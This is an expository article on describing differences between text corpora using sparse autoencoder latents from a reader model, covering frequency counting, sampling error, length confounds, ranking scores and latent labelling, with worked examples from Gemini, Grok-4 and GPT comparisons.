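# Explaining differences between text corpora with sparse autoencoder features

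## What it means to describe the difference between two corpora

Corpus comparison is the study of how two collections of text differ. The collections can be any kind of writing, such as newspapers from two decades, film descriptions from two genres, or the replies of two chatbots. The traditional tools are word counts and statistical distances. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models to describe the differences in plain sentences. More recently, some have used sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that split a language model's internal activity into thousands of properties that a program can count separately.

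Describing the difference between two corpora can mean finding what appears more often in one than in the other. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares replies from the stable and preview versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. Markdown tables (grids typed with pipes and hyphens) appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. The stable version's replies were more narrative and conversational. Nobody had documented these changes, and they are easy to miss by eye. Someone who read twenty replies from each version would see about three tables from the preview and none from the stable version, and could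 well attribute the difference to chance.

Papers on the method call this "dataset diffing" or "data diffing". When the texts come from two language models, the usual name is "model diffing", which also covers comparisons of the models' internals.

### The task, stated formally

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, turned the question into an optimisation problem. Let D₀ and D₁ be two distributions of texts, and let s be a short sentence about a text, such as "is military-related" or "is longer in sentence length". The sentence defines a function h_s that takes one text from each side. Its value h_s(x₁, x₀) is 1 if people consider x₁ more s than x₀, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the sentence with the highest classification accuracy,

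CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)],

where E stands for the average over random draws of x₀ from D₀ and x₁ from D₁. In other words: draw one text from each corpus, hide where they came from, and guess that the one which fits the sentence better comes from D₁. CA is the share of correct guesses.

The Gemini tables make a useful worked example, because most pairs of replies contain no table at all and therefore tie. The automatic stand-in for human judgement that Zhong and colleagues use counts a tie as one half. Suppose a yes-or-no property holds for a share p₁ of D₁ and a share p₀ of D₀. Then p₁(1 − p₀) of the random pairs point the right way and p₀(1 − p₁) point the wrong way. The first minus the second is simply p₁ − p₀, so

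CA = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀).

For the tables this comes to ½ + ½(0.139 − 0.007), or 0.566. Any user of the model would notice this change within a week, yet it is almost no help in telling which version wrote a given reply. The formula also means that, for properties of this kind, ranking sentences by CA gives the same order as ranking them by the difference in frequency, which is what the later work on sparse autoencoders reports.

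Each candidate sentence s is a hypothesis that some property is more common in one corpus than in the other. By definition, its truth depends on what people consider "more s", which Zhong and colleagues decide by a majority vote among crowdworkers. They concede that there is no canonical answer, because annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about, for example, whether a sentence is offensive.

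A hypothesis can score highly without being the right explanation. Several research groups had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. Its subjective sentences came from film reviews and its supposedly objective ones from plot summaries. "Is subjective" and "is a quote from a film review" therefore both separate the two halves, and a person who saw only the scores could accept either. One short sentence often cannot cover every difference between two corpora, so the methods return a ranked list of hypotheses.

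### Distances and word counts

One way to compare two corpora with much less computation is to measure how far apart they are. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, with similar documents near each other. *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are* (Ackerman, Kour and Farchi, 2023) describes each corpus as a cloud of these points, with a metric giving the distance between two clouds. The choice of metric matters a good deal, because one that relies on nearest neighbours can put two corpora close together when each document has a near match in the other corpus, even if the clouds as a whole lie far apart.

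MAUVE, a popular measure for machine-written text, embeds every text from both samples, clusters the vectors, and compares how the two samples are spread over the clusters. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that the score depends on the number of texts and the number of clusters, and that under the standard setting it had not stabilized at 5,000 samples. It also depends on the embedding. If the vector comes from the last token of a text, the score does not detect random replacements near the beginning. If the vector is an average over all tokens, the score falls almost to zero once stray marker tokens make up a tenth of the text, and can no longer separate moderate damage from severe.

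Their own measure, SOL, treats each text as a cloud of token vectors and compares the two collections of clouds. It proved more stable and agreed better with human rankings. But it is still a single number, and even a perfect distance between the two Gemini versions would only show that they differ, without identifying the word "table". Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, criticize the whole literature on distribution shift (how data change between settings) for the same reason. Most of it, they argue, detects that something changed, while the people who have to act need to know what changed.

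Word counts do better here because their output is readable. The simplest method subtracts each word's share of corpus 1 from its share of corpus 2 and sorts the words by the size of the difference. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) recommends this only for a first look, since it favours words that are common everywhere. For example, a word that goes from 5.0% of corpus 1 to 5.5% of corpus 2 outranks one that goes from 0% to 0.4%, although the second word is probably more informative. It helps to weight each word by how unexpected it is.

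Significance tests are another remedy, but *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) points out that the standard tests treat a corpus as if each word were drawn independently. Real corpora are built from whole texts, grammar restricts which word can follow which, and the same word tends to be repeated within a text. A long article about whales, for example, uses the word "whale" many times.

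Better statistics cannot fix the problems with using words as the unit of comparison, however. The same word changes its meaning with dialect, slang and subject, as Gallagher and colleagues note, and much of the difference between two corpora is not tied to particular words. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other leading models and found that Grok-4 more often clarifies ambiguities. One of the prompts is a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends by asking how many have left the basket. Grok-4's reply points out that the riddle never mentions a basket before the final question, then answers each possible interpretation separately. Its vocabulary is eggs, cartons and baskets, like that of any other reply to the riddle, so a word count would not reveal the difference.

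### Sparse autoencoders and the reader model

Ideally, the units used to compare corpora would be countable, like words, but would also reflect context. Language models build such representations internally, but in a form that is hard to interpret. A model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation x. The individual numbers are rarely informative, because single neurons often respond to unrelated inputs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for using sparse autoencoders.

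A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites x as a list that is longer but almost entirely zeros:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset, and applies σ, a non-linear function that in the common version sets every negative number to zero. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activation from a. Each column of W_dec is one item in a dictionary, so x̂ is a sum of dictionary items, each taken in the amount that a specifies, plus a constant. Training minimises

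‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries of a and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the network gives up to get more zeros. This penalty forces the network to rebuild each token's activation from a few dictionary items, which tend to match patterns that recur in text. Without it, the network could pass x through unchanged and learn nothing, because the dictionary has more items than x has numbers.

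Jiang and colleagues work mostly with an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, using a dataset of a million chatbot conversations. Its dictionary has 65,536 items. According to *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post by the same team, an average of 121 are active at a time, fewer than one in five hundred. (This SAE apparently enforces sparsity by keeping only the strongest activations in each batch, where the formula above uses a penalty.)

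Such a dictionary item is called a latent, and it fires on a token when its entry in a is above zero. The tokens on which a latent fires usually have something in common. A language model compares passages where the latent fires with passages where it does not, then describes what the tokens share in a short phrase, the label. Labels in the Goodfire dictionary include military officer ranks, will-they-won't-they plots, and polite hedging phrases. The post suggests thinking of the labels as tags that the SAE attaches to every text at once.

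The latents' labels can be wrong. When the team compared ordinary chatbot replies with replies in an "organized" style, one of the three latents with the largest increase was labeled as being about the Qt software framework and technology terms beginning with Q. The latent had picked up a real difference, probably the "Q" that introduces each question in a question-and-answer layout, but its label misdescribed it.

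Latents can capture properties of a text that ordinary embeddings miss. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop, the standard embedding returned a passage about models losing track of a conversation, while the SAE returned a French text that kept repeating "de la peur et de la peur". The embedding matched the topic of the query, whereas the latents matched the property it described, which is often what one wants when describing how two corpora differ.

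Interpretability researchers normally train an SAE on the model they hope to understand. Here the object of study is the text, so any capable model can serve as the reader. The reader model processes each document as ordinary input, and the SAE converts the resulting activations into latents. The procedure doesn't depend on who or what wrote the document, so it also works on text from closed models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Jiang and colleagues passed replies by Grok-4 and GPT-5 through the same Llama reader, along with film descriptions, internet comments and abstracts from biology papers. Because every corpus goes through the same SAE, a latent's counts in different corpora are directly comparable.

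The drawback is that the dictionary limits what the method can find. In a related test, Jiang and colleagues planted Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection, then looked for the pairing of Croatian and emojis with a smaller reader model, Gemma 2 2B, and a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, but did not find it. That dictionary had no latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label.

A larger reader helps on some corpora but not others. The team compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the 8-billion-parameter version by measuring how well new labels predicted where latents fire. The larger reader did clearly better on GPT-5's replies, which resemble the conversations used to train both SAEs. On biology abstracts and on the Pile, a mixed collection of web and academic text, the two performed about equally.

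### Two routes and how to compare them

One way to describe the difference between two corpora is to compare how often each latent fires in them. The reader model processes every document, and a program calculates the share of documents in each corpus that activate each latent. The latents with the largest gaps between the corpora become candidates. A language model then relabels them and condenses the overlapping ones into a handful of hypotheses. The dictionary existed before anyone chose the corpora, so the search covers tens of thousands of properties that nobody had to think of beforehand.

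The other way is to prompt a language model directly with texts from both corpora and ask how they differ. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2022, using one model to propose hypotheses from a few samples and a second to check them on more. In newer versions, a model lists the differences between two replies to each prompt, and a further step groups these differences into common themes. The model can use any description that language allows, but it compares only a few texts at a time, and a slight shift in frequency across a thousand documents may not be visible in any one pair.

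Both routes use language models for much of the work. The SAE pipeline needs them for labels and summaries, and on both routes a language model usually judges whether each document has a proposed property. The routes differ in whether counting or reading comes first, and three criteria bear on the choice between them.

Accuracy is whether the hypotheses hold up when the judge checks them. Cost depends mostly on how many tokens the language models must process. The main studies differ on these two criteria. Jiang and colleagues report that the SAE found larger differences than direct prompting, and that prompting cost two to eight times as much. Kempf and colleagues built a better prompting pipeline and found it about as accurate as the SAE.

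Subtlety is harder to define, because a difference can be subtle if it is rare, small, or hard to put into words. In the Gemini tables example, direct prompting and the SAE pipeline both found the change but described it differently. Direct prompting described it as the use of tables to present organised information, while the SAE pipeline described it as more pipe and hyphen characters.

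## Counting how often each latent fires and ranking the differences

The SAE method found the pipes and hyphens in Gemini's replies by counting the documents in which each latent fires. The reader model processes the text at this stage but generates none. The rest is arithmetic, and most of the possible errors in it are familiar from statistics.

### From tokens to documents

Suppose a reply is 300 tokens long. Jiang and colleagues run it through Llama 3.3 70B and take the activation at layer 50 for each token. The SAE encodes each activation as 65,536 latent values, nearly all of them zero, which gives a grid with 300 rows and 65,536 columns. Longer replies have more rows, so a program can't directly compare grids from replies of different lengths. Max-pooling solves this by keeping only the largest value in each column, which turns every document into a single row of 65,536 numbers.

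The next step, binarising, discards the size of those numbers. If a_i,t is the value of latent i on token t of document d, then

z_i(d) = 1 if max_t a_i,t > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The latent frequency in a corpus D is the share of its documents that have a 1:

f_i(D) = (1/|D|) Σ z_i(d), summed over all documents d in D.

The frequency difference between corpora A and B is f_i(A) − f_i(B).

The paper gives two cut-offs for counting a document. In the main text, more than one of the document's tokens must activate the latent, while in the appendix one token is enough. Only the appendix version fits the max-pooling, because a maximum above zero shows that the latent fired but not on how many tokens.

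Counting documents avoids a problem with word counts, which a single repetitive document can inflate. An article that mentions whales fifty times adds one to a whale latent's count, the same as an article that mentions them once. However, the count doesn't capture how often a feature appears within each document. If one chatbot hedges once in every reply and another hedges in every sentence, a hedging latent has the same frequency in both corpora, so the difference is zero.

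The counts can also depend on whether the reader model gets the prompt along with the reply, because a language model's activation at a token depends on all the text before it. For example, "Yes, it does" can activate different latents when the question comes first. Jiang and colleagues feed the reader model only the replies. Kempf and colleagues include the prompts but otherwise count in the same way. Jiang and colleagues also kept to texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of the service that ran the SAE for them.

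### From frequencies to a ranked list

To compare two corpora, the program subtracts each latent's frequency in one corpus from its frequency in the other, drops every latent whose difference is below 0.03, and keeps the 200 with the largest differences. A language model then relabels them. Kempf and colleagues rank by the absolute size of the difference, so the list can include latents that are more common in either corpus.

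When there are more than two corpora, Jiang and colleagues name one of them the target and subtract the highest frequency among the others from the target's. Suppose a latent fires in 30% of Grok-4's replies, 28% of GPT-5's, and 5% of the replies of each of eight other models. The difference is 0.02, and the latent drops out even though Grok-4 is far above the average. This is right if the aim is to find what sets Grok-4 apart from every other model. The rule also gives some protection against chance differences, because the highest of nine noisy frequencies tends to be an overestimate, which shrinks the target's lead. However, it only finds latents that fire more often in the target. To find a habit that every model except Grok-4 has, one would subtract Grok-4's frequency from the lowest frequency among the others.

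The team used a different rule to study how OpenAI's models changed over five generations, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. They kept the latents whose frequency rose at every step, sorted them by the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and relabelled the top 50. A latent with the same underlying frequency in all five corpora would still rise at every step by chance once in 120 times. Among 65,536 latents, as many as 550 could pass the first filter this way, so it is important to sort by the size of the difference.

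### Sampling error and the size of the search

A frequency difference is an estimate from a sample, and a different set of documents would give a slightly different number. Suppose each corpus has 1,000 documents, and a latent fires in 120 documents of A and 70 of B. The difference is 0.05. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, is

SE = √[0.12 × 0.88 / 1000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1000] ≈ 0.013.

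Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z ≈ 3.8. If both corpora came from the same source, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.4 times in 10,000. That would be strong evidence of a real difference if the latent had been chosen in advance.

But this latent came from a search over 65,536 latents, and 65,536 × 0.00014 is about 9. Two corpora with no real difference could therefore produce about nine latents that look at least this convincing, though the true number is probably lower because many latents fire too rarely to reach such a z. Nine false leads matter little if several hundred latents pass the same threshold. If the corpora are nearly identical, though, false leads could make up the whole list, and each would still get a plausible label.

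The strictest standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.00000076 per latent, or z ≈ 4.95, so the example latent would have to fire in about 138 documents of A instead of 120. This is stricter than most analysts need, because the correction is designed to avoid even one false lead and doesn't account for the overlap among many latents.

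A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false leads among the selected latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes doing this with Model-X knockoffs. A knockoff is, roughly, a synthetic copy of a latent that has the same statistical relations to the other latents but no link of its own to the outcome. The analyst keeps only the latents whose link to the outcome is clearly stronger than that of their knockoffs. Permutation tests, which linguists use for keywords, would also work here. A program shuffles which documents belong to which corpus, recounts, and records the largest difference. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance can produce, and it takes little compute because the reader model does not have to run again.

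Jiang and colleagues describe no significance test and no correction for the number of latents. Their threshold of 0.03 filters out some chance differences, but it is too lax for common latents and too strict for rare ones. With 1,000 documents per corpus, about 18% of the latents that fire in half of all documents would show a difference of 0.03 or more by chance, as would about 2.5% of those that fire in a tenth of all documents. A latent that fires in 25 documents of A and none of B has a difference of only 0.025, so the threshold removes it. That split would occur by chance about once in 20 million tries, which is rare enough to pass even the Bonferroni correction.

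Another remedy is to select latents on one set of documents and test them on another. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* with HypotheSAEs, a method that uses latents to find what predicts an outcome, such as a speaker's party or the clicks on a headline. They produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets and had a language model mark which held-out texts had each property. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant at p < 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. They could correct for just 20 tests per dataset, instead of one for every latent, because they had searched over the latents on other documents. The example latent would pass this threshold easily if it again fired in 120 and 70 documents in a fresh sample.

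Jiang and colleagues also have a language model check each hypothesis against the same documents used to generate it. This can expose a wrong label, but it gives much less protection against chance differences, because a property that happens to be overrepresented in the sample will still be overrepresented when the model counts it.

Jiang and colleagues did apply one remedy, as did Kempf and colleagues, by giving every model the same prompts. Otherwise a chatbot that happened to receive more coding questions would seem more inclined to write about code. Matching the prompts also allows a more sensitive test. Suppose the latent fires in both models' replies to 60 prompts, only in A's replies to another 60, and only in B's replies to 10. The test is whether a split of 60 to 10 could come from coin flips. It gives z = (60 − 10)/√(60 + 10) ≈ 6.0, compared with 3.8 when the two sets of replies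 are treated as unrelated. Ranking by frequency difference ignores the matching, since it only compares the totals.

### The effect of document length

Larger samples and stricter tests do not help if the counts differ for an uninteresting reason, most obviously document length. A latent counts as firing in a document if it fires on even one token, so a longer document gives it more chances.

Suppose a latent has a 0.001 chance of firing on any token, whatever the text is about. The chance that it fires at least once in n tokens is

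1 − (1 − 0.001)^n.

The latent fires in about 18% of 200-token documents and 33% of 400-token documents. If the documents in A have 400 tokens and those in B have 200, the frequency difference is 0.15, five times the threshold, with no difference in content. With 1,000 documents per corpus, z is about 7.6, so the latent passes every correction above. Adding more documents would increase z further.

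The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw. Real latents tend to fire in clusters, which weakens the effect. A latent for French text fires throughout a French document and hardly ever in an English one, so doubling a document's length changes little. Latents that fire occasionally in almost any text are the most affected. Requiring more than one activated token, as in the main text of Jiang and colleagues, helps only partly. The frequencies in the example fall to 1.7% and 6.1%, but the difference of 0.044 is still above the threshold.

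Matching on prompts doesn't solve this, because one model can answer the same question at twice the length of another. Length may itself be a difference worth reporting, but a simple token count would show it. In a list of 200 latents, many could reflect only differences in length.

The simplest remedy is to cut every document to the same number of tokens, but this loses whatever comes at the end, such as the offers of further help that often close Grok-4's replies. Another is to sort the documents into bands by length and compare only within each band. Jiang and colleagues describe neither method. Movva and colleagues came closer with speeches from the US Congress. They split any speech longer than ten sentences into chunks of ten and used at most the first five chunks.

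Their SAE's design also limits the effect. Its input is an embedding of the whole text rather than the single-token activations that Jiang and colleagues use, so there is nothing to max-pool. For the speeches, it had 4,096 latents and kept at most 32 active per text. A long text therefore can't have more active latents than a short one, although length may still influence which ones fire.

Length is one example of a covariate, a property of the documents that can differ between corpora and distort the comparison. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives another example from speeches to Congress, where language about national parks predicts the speaker's party only because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

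To correct for this, they divide the documents into groups by the covariate and subtract each group's average from both the latent activations and the corpus labels. Any remaining difference can only come from within the groups. They also give more weight to documents from small groups, so that large groups do not dominate. Suppose the covariate is length, and a quarter of A's documents have 200 tokens and the rest have 400, while in B the proportions are reversed. The latent from the example would fire in 29% of A's documents and 22% of B's, but the difference within each length group would be zero, so the latent would drop out.

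Xu and colleagues tested the method on bill summaries in which they had planted differences in topic. When the topics of interest were rare in one corpus, the adjusted method's hypotheses scored 0.73 for similarity to the planted differences, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 without the adjustment.

The subtraction assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. In a second test, Xu and colleagues made some topics more common in A before 2011 and more common in B afterwards. Such a difference can cancel out completely when counted over the whole period. The subtraction did not help here, but a model that let each latent's effect vary by period scored 0.60, compared with 0.48 without any adjustment. This flexible model had not helped with the rare topics, so the analyst has to decide which problem is more likely. The analyst also has to name the covariates, because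 neither method can identify them. Both methods need categories, so the analyst would first have to divide a continuous quantity such as length into bands.

### Other ways to rank the latents

Even with perfect counts, there is more than one way to decide which latents differ most. The table compares four latents across two corpora of 1,000 documents each, using four possible scores. The ratio score adds 0.5 to each document count to avoid dividing by zero.

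| Documents in A and B | Frequency difference | Ratio | z | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 and 500 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| 120 and 70 | 0.050 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 25 and 0 | 0.025 | 51 | 5.0 | 0.51 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.003 | 7 | 1.7 | 0.50 |

The frequency difference favours latents that are common everywhere, just as it favours common words, but it is easy to interpret. A difference of 0.05 means that five more documents in every hundred have the property, which a judge can check directly.

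Ratios bring out rare latents, which may be the interesting ones if the analyst is looking for unusual behaviour. Log-odds, the logarithm of [f_A/(1 − f_A)] ÷ [f_B/(1 − f_B)], give almost the same order when both frequencies are small. However, a handful of documents can put a latent near the top. If a latent fires in only three documents, all three come from the same corpus by luck a quarter of the time. Ranking by z takes the number of documents into account and moves the latent with 25 documents to first place. But with very large corpora, z can be high for differences too small to matter.

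The separation score, which Movva and colleagues use to evaluate hypotheses, groups documents by whether the latent fires rather than by corpus. It is the share of documents from A among those where the latent fires, minus the same share among those where it doesn't. For the latent that fires in 120 documents of A and 70 of B, this is 120/190 − 880/1810, or about 0.15. Like the ratio, it gives a very high score to a latent that fires in three documents of A and nowhere else.

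Another option is to compare mean activations, which keep the information about strength that binarising discards. A latent for hedging could then distinguish a chatbot that hedges constantly from one that hedges once per reply, if the latent activates more strongly when there is more hedging. However, latents differ in their typical activation size, so their means are not on a common scale, and a few documents with extreme values can determine the result.

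All of these scores treat each latent separately. If five latents respond to Markdown tables, all five will be near the top. HypotheSAEs avoids some of this repetition by training a single classifier on all the latents at once. To compare two corpora, let y be 1 for documents from A and 0 for documents from B, and let Z be the matrix of latent activations, with one row per document. The classifier chooses a weight for each latent by minimising

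loss(y, Zβ) + λ‖β‖₁.

The first term is the error in predicting which corpus each document comes from. The second is the same kind of penalty that keeps an SAE sparse, and it pushes most weights to exactly zero. The program adjusts λ until the number of latents with non-zero weights equals the number of hypotheses wanted. Once one table latent has a non-zero weight, the other four add little to the prediction, so their weights will usually be zero.

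This method is suited to producing a short list of distinct hypotheses. It is less suitable for a complete inventory, because which of several similar latents it keeps can be close to arbitrary. Each latent's weight also depends on the other latents in the model, so the weights are harder to interpret than differences in frequency.

The evidence that the classifier picks better latents is weak. In the test with rare topics, Xu and colleagues compared the classifier with a version of the separation score that contrasts the most strongly activating texts with texts where the latent does not fire. When the topics were equally common in both corpora, hypotheses from the classifier scored 0.56 for similarity to the planted differences, and those from the separation score scored 0.49. At one of the two more uneven settings, the separation score did slightly better. These gaps are small compared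 with the variation between runs. Neither study compared the simple frequency difference with the classifier.

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, rank latents by the whole distribution of their activations. They built the method for images, so a vision model takes the place of the reader model. For each latent, a program makes one histogram of its activations in set A and another for set B, then measures how far apart the two are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

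JSD = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M).

M is the average of the two histograms, and KL is a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The divergence doesn't show which set has more of the property, but the sign of the difference in mean activation does. If the activations were binarised and the two sets were the same size, ranking by divergence would give nearly the same order as ranking by z. With the full activations, the divergence can also detect a latent that fires equally often in both sets but more strongly in one.

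To test the ranking, Flora and colleagues built pairs of image sets that are mostly alike. In one pair, both sets are mostly ordinary pictures of dogs, but a small share of the first also shows surfboards and a small share of the second shows motorcycles. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of its description and the expected word. The latent ranking averaged 0.55, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff, an earlier method that captions the images and has a language model compare the captions. VisDiff also tended to do worse as the differing images became rarer, while the latent ranking showed almost no such trend.

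LatentDiff has a second branch that ranks images instead of latents, to find differences that the dictionary doesn't cover. It trains a small classifier on the vision model's embeddings to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's output approximates the log density ratio, log[p_A(h)/p_B(h)], which is high when an image with embedding h is much more typical of A than of B. A captioning model describes the images with the most extreme values, usually fewer than ten, and a language model summarises the captions. The equivalent for text would be to have a language model read only the few documents most typical of each corpus. That might have helped with the Croatian texts full of emojis, for which the smaller dictionary had no latent.

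## Turning latents into sentences

The ranking produces a list of latent numbers, which are useful only once someone works out what makes each latent fire. For example, latent 30,037, which fires in 4% of one corpus and 1% of another, responds to a model stuck in a repetitive loop. Jiang and colleagues use a language model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to interpret the latents. The model first labels each latent separately, then condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses.

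### How a latent gets its label

For each latent, a program picks ten documents in which the latent fires and ten in which it does not. In the first ten, the program puts double angle brackets around every token where the latent's activation is above zero. A language model is then prompted for the most specific and concise property that the first group has and the second lacks. It returns a short label and a one-sentence description of the form "This document contains X".

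The prompt includes instructions for the model to look beyond the marked tokens, because activations also depend on the text before them. A latent for polite refusals might fire on the "but" that follows "I'm sorry", and someone who saw only the marked token would mistake it for a latent about the word "but". The model is also instructed to ignore marks on the special token that ends a chat turn, since those marks give no information about the content.

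The unmarked documents matter as much as the marked ones, because the label describes the difference between the two groups. Suppose a latent fires on requests for insults. Ten random documents from a chat corpus will mostly be harmless, so the label "offensive request" separates the groups well. The prompt calls for the most specific property, but the examples contain no evidence against the broader one. If the unmarked group included other kinds of offensive request, the broad label would no longer separate the two.

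A poor choice of documents can also produce a wrong label. In their study of five generations of OpenAI models, Jiang and colleagues took twenty firing documents from GPT-5's replies and twenty non-firing documents from GPT-3.5-turbo's. The label could therefore describe any trait that is common in GPT-5's replies and missing from GPT-3.5-turbo's, even if the latent doesn't respond to it. Drawing both groups from the same model's replies would avoid this.

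### Relabelling on the corpora at hand

The Goodfire SAE comes with stock labels for 61,521 of its 65,536 latents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest are missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. The stock labels describe what makes each latent fire in chatbot conversations, which can be too narrow for other text. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* mentions a latent that is labeled as being about black holes but simply fires on the word "black". It turned up in a study of offensive internet comments, among latents related to religion, race and gender. The label could mislead an analyst into thinking that the comments discussed astronomy.

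For this reason, Jiang and colleagues relabel the top 200 latents using documents from the corpora they are comparing. The language model reads twenty documents per latent, or 4,000 in total. Relabelling the whole dictionary would require reading about 1.3 million documents, so it makes sense to rank the latents before labelling them.

Relabelling a latent can lead an analyst to a test they would be unlikely to think of from the stock label. One latent had the stock label "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". Its new label, based on chatbot replies, described text that personifies objects and settings by giving them light, sound or motion. The team then tested whether newer OpenAI models personify objects more when they play a character, and found that they do.

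Some evidence from document retrieval also suggests that labels work best on text similar to the text used to produce them. The team's retrieval method finds the latents whose labels resemble a query, then ranks documents by how strongly those latents activate. When the team relabelled all the latents using the Pile and chatbot conversations, retrieval improved on collections similar to those two sources.

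### From two hundred labels to ten hypotheses

A list of 200 labels is still too long, and many of them overlap, so another prompt gives the language model all 200 latents at once. Each comes with its description, its frequency difference, one document where it fires and one where it does not. The prompt also includes the question "What are the most significant, interesting differences?", which an analyst can replace with a narrower one. The model returns at most ten hypotheses, each with a list of the latents that support it.

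The prompt includes a warning that some descriptions are wrong and an instruction to disregard any latent whose description does not fit the marked tokens. One marked document gives the model little evidence for that decision. The team's earlier post included a separate step that scored each description and removed latents with low scores, but the paper does not describe one.

When several latents point to the same property, the summariser should merge them into one hypothesis. It then assigns that hypothesis the largest of their frequency differences, which can be far from the true difference. Suppose two latents for tables have differences of 0.12 and 0.08. The difference for "contains a table" is about 0.12 if both fire in the same documents, but 0.20 if they never fire in the same document. The assigned number is provisional, because a judge later counts the documents that fit the merged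 hypothesis.

The wording has to suit that judge, who is given one document at a time and no information about latents. Each hypothesis starts with "This response" and describes the property in one or two sentences, without naming a model. The prompt requires enough detail that a response without the property could not pass. For example, one hypothesis about GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, describes a Markdown-style table and lists the vertical bars, header separators and column headers that the judge should look for.

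The hypotheses are not always clearly distinct, although the prompt requires them to be. One hypothesis for Grok-4 is that it politely offers further help, and another is that it asks for more context with phrases like "let me know". Grok-4's reply to the egg riddle ends with a sentence asking for more context and promising to reassess, which could count towards both.

Merging can also produce a description that fits almost any text. In one comparison, the team told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated and looked for changes in its answers to coding problems. One hypothesis was that the replies use periods, commas, colons and several other punctuation marks at the end of a sentence, phrase or code block in explanatory text. Nearly all explanatory text does this. The judge found the property more often in the evaluation replies, but it was probably detecting explanations, which other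 hypotheses in the same list describe better.

### Labels that are vague, shared or mixed

For the "organized" style of chatbot reply, which produced the mistaken label about the Qt framework, another label was better than it looked. The latent with the largest frequency difference had a stock label about question-and-answer transitions in educational content, which GPT-5 rated as merely related to the word "organized". But the instruction for this style was to structure each reply as an FAQ, so the label was wrong only about the educational content. It was right about the layout and more informative than the word "organized". The *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* post gives cases like this as a reason to read the documents as well as the labels.

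Labels can also fail to distinguish between latents. The same post reports that 537 latents in the Goodfire dictionary share the label "Offensive request from the user". The labelling prompt includes no comparison between a latent and its near-duplicates, so some of these latents may respond to different kinds of offensive request despite sharing a label. Others may be mislabelled, since the post notes that these latents often fire on text that is not offensive.

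Shared labels make it hard to judge the strength of the evidence. If twenty latents with the same label appear in the top 200, they could be twenty aspects of one difference or twenty copies of the same count. A real difference can also disappear when many latents each capture only part of it. Suppose offensive requests are 5 percentage points more common in corpus A, and ten latents each respond to a different tenth of them. Each latent then has a difference of about 0.005, far below the threshold of 0.03, so none reaches the labelling step.

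Some latents have no single meaning to label. Jiang and colleagues list one that responds to words about "millions" or "military" in various languages, apparently because they start with the same letters. A language model using this label predicted where the latent would fire with 87.5% accuracy. But if the latent fires more often in one corpus, an analyst cannot tell from the label alone whether that corpus mentions soldiers or large numbers more often, and has to look at the marked tokens to find out.

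### Latents that fail to fire

A latent may not fire on every text that fits its label, even when the label is good. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent does not fire because a more specific one does. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent for mathematics that does not fire on algebra because there is also a latent for algebra.

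This happens because training rewards the SAE for using few latents. Every algebra text is also a mathematics text, so the dictionary item for algebra can include whatever the two have in common. Once it does, activating the mathematics latent as well would add to the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction.

Absorption can create a false difference between corpora. Suppose corpora A and B each have 1,000 documents, 300 of them about mathematics, and that 200 of the mathematics documents in A and 50 in B are about algebra. A mathematics latent that never fires on algebra will fire in 100 documents of A and 250 of B. The frequency difference of −0.15 suggests that B has far more mathematics, although both have the same amount. Absorption can also hide a real difference. If A has 400 mathematics documents, including 300 on algebra, and B has 200, including 100 on algebra, the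 latent fires in 100 documents of each.

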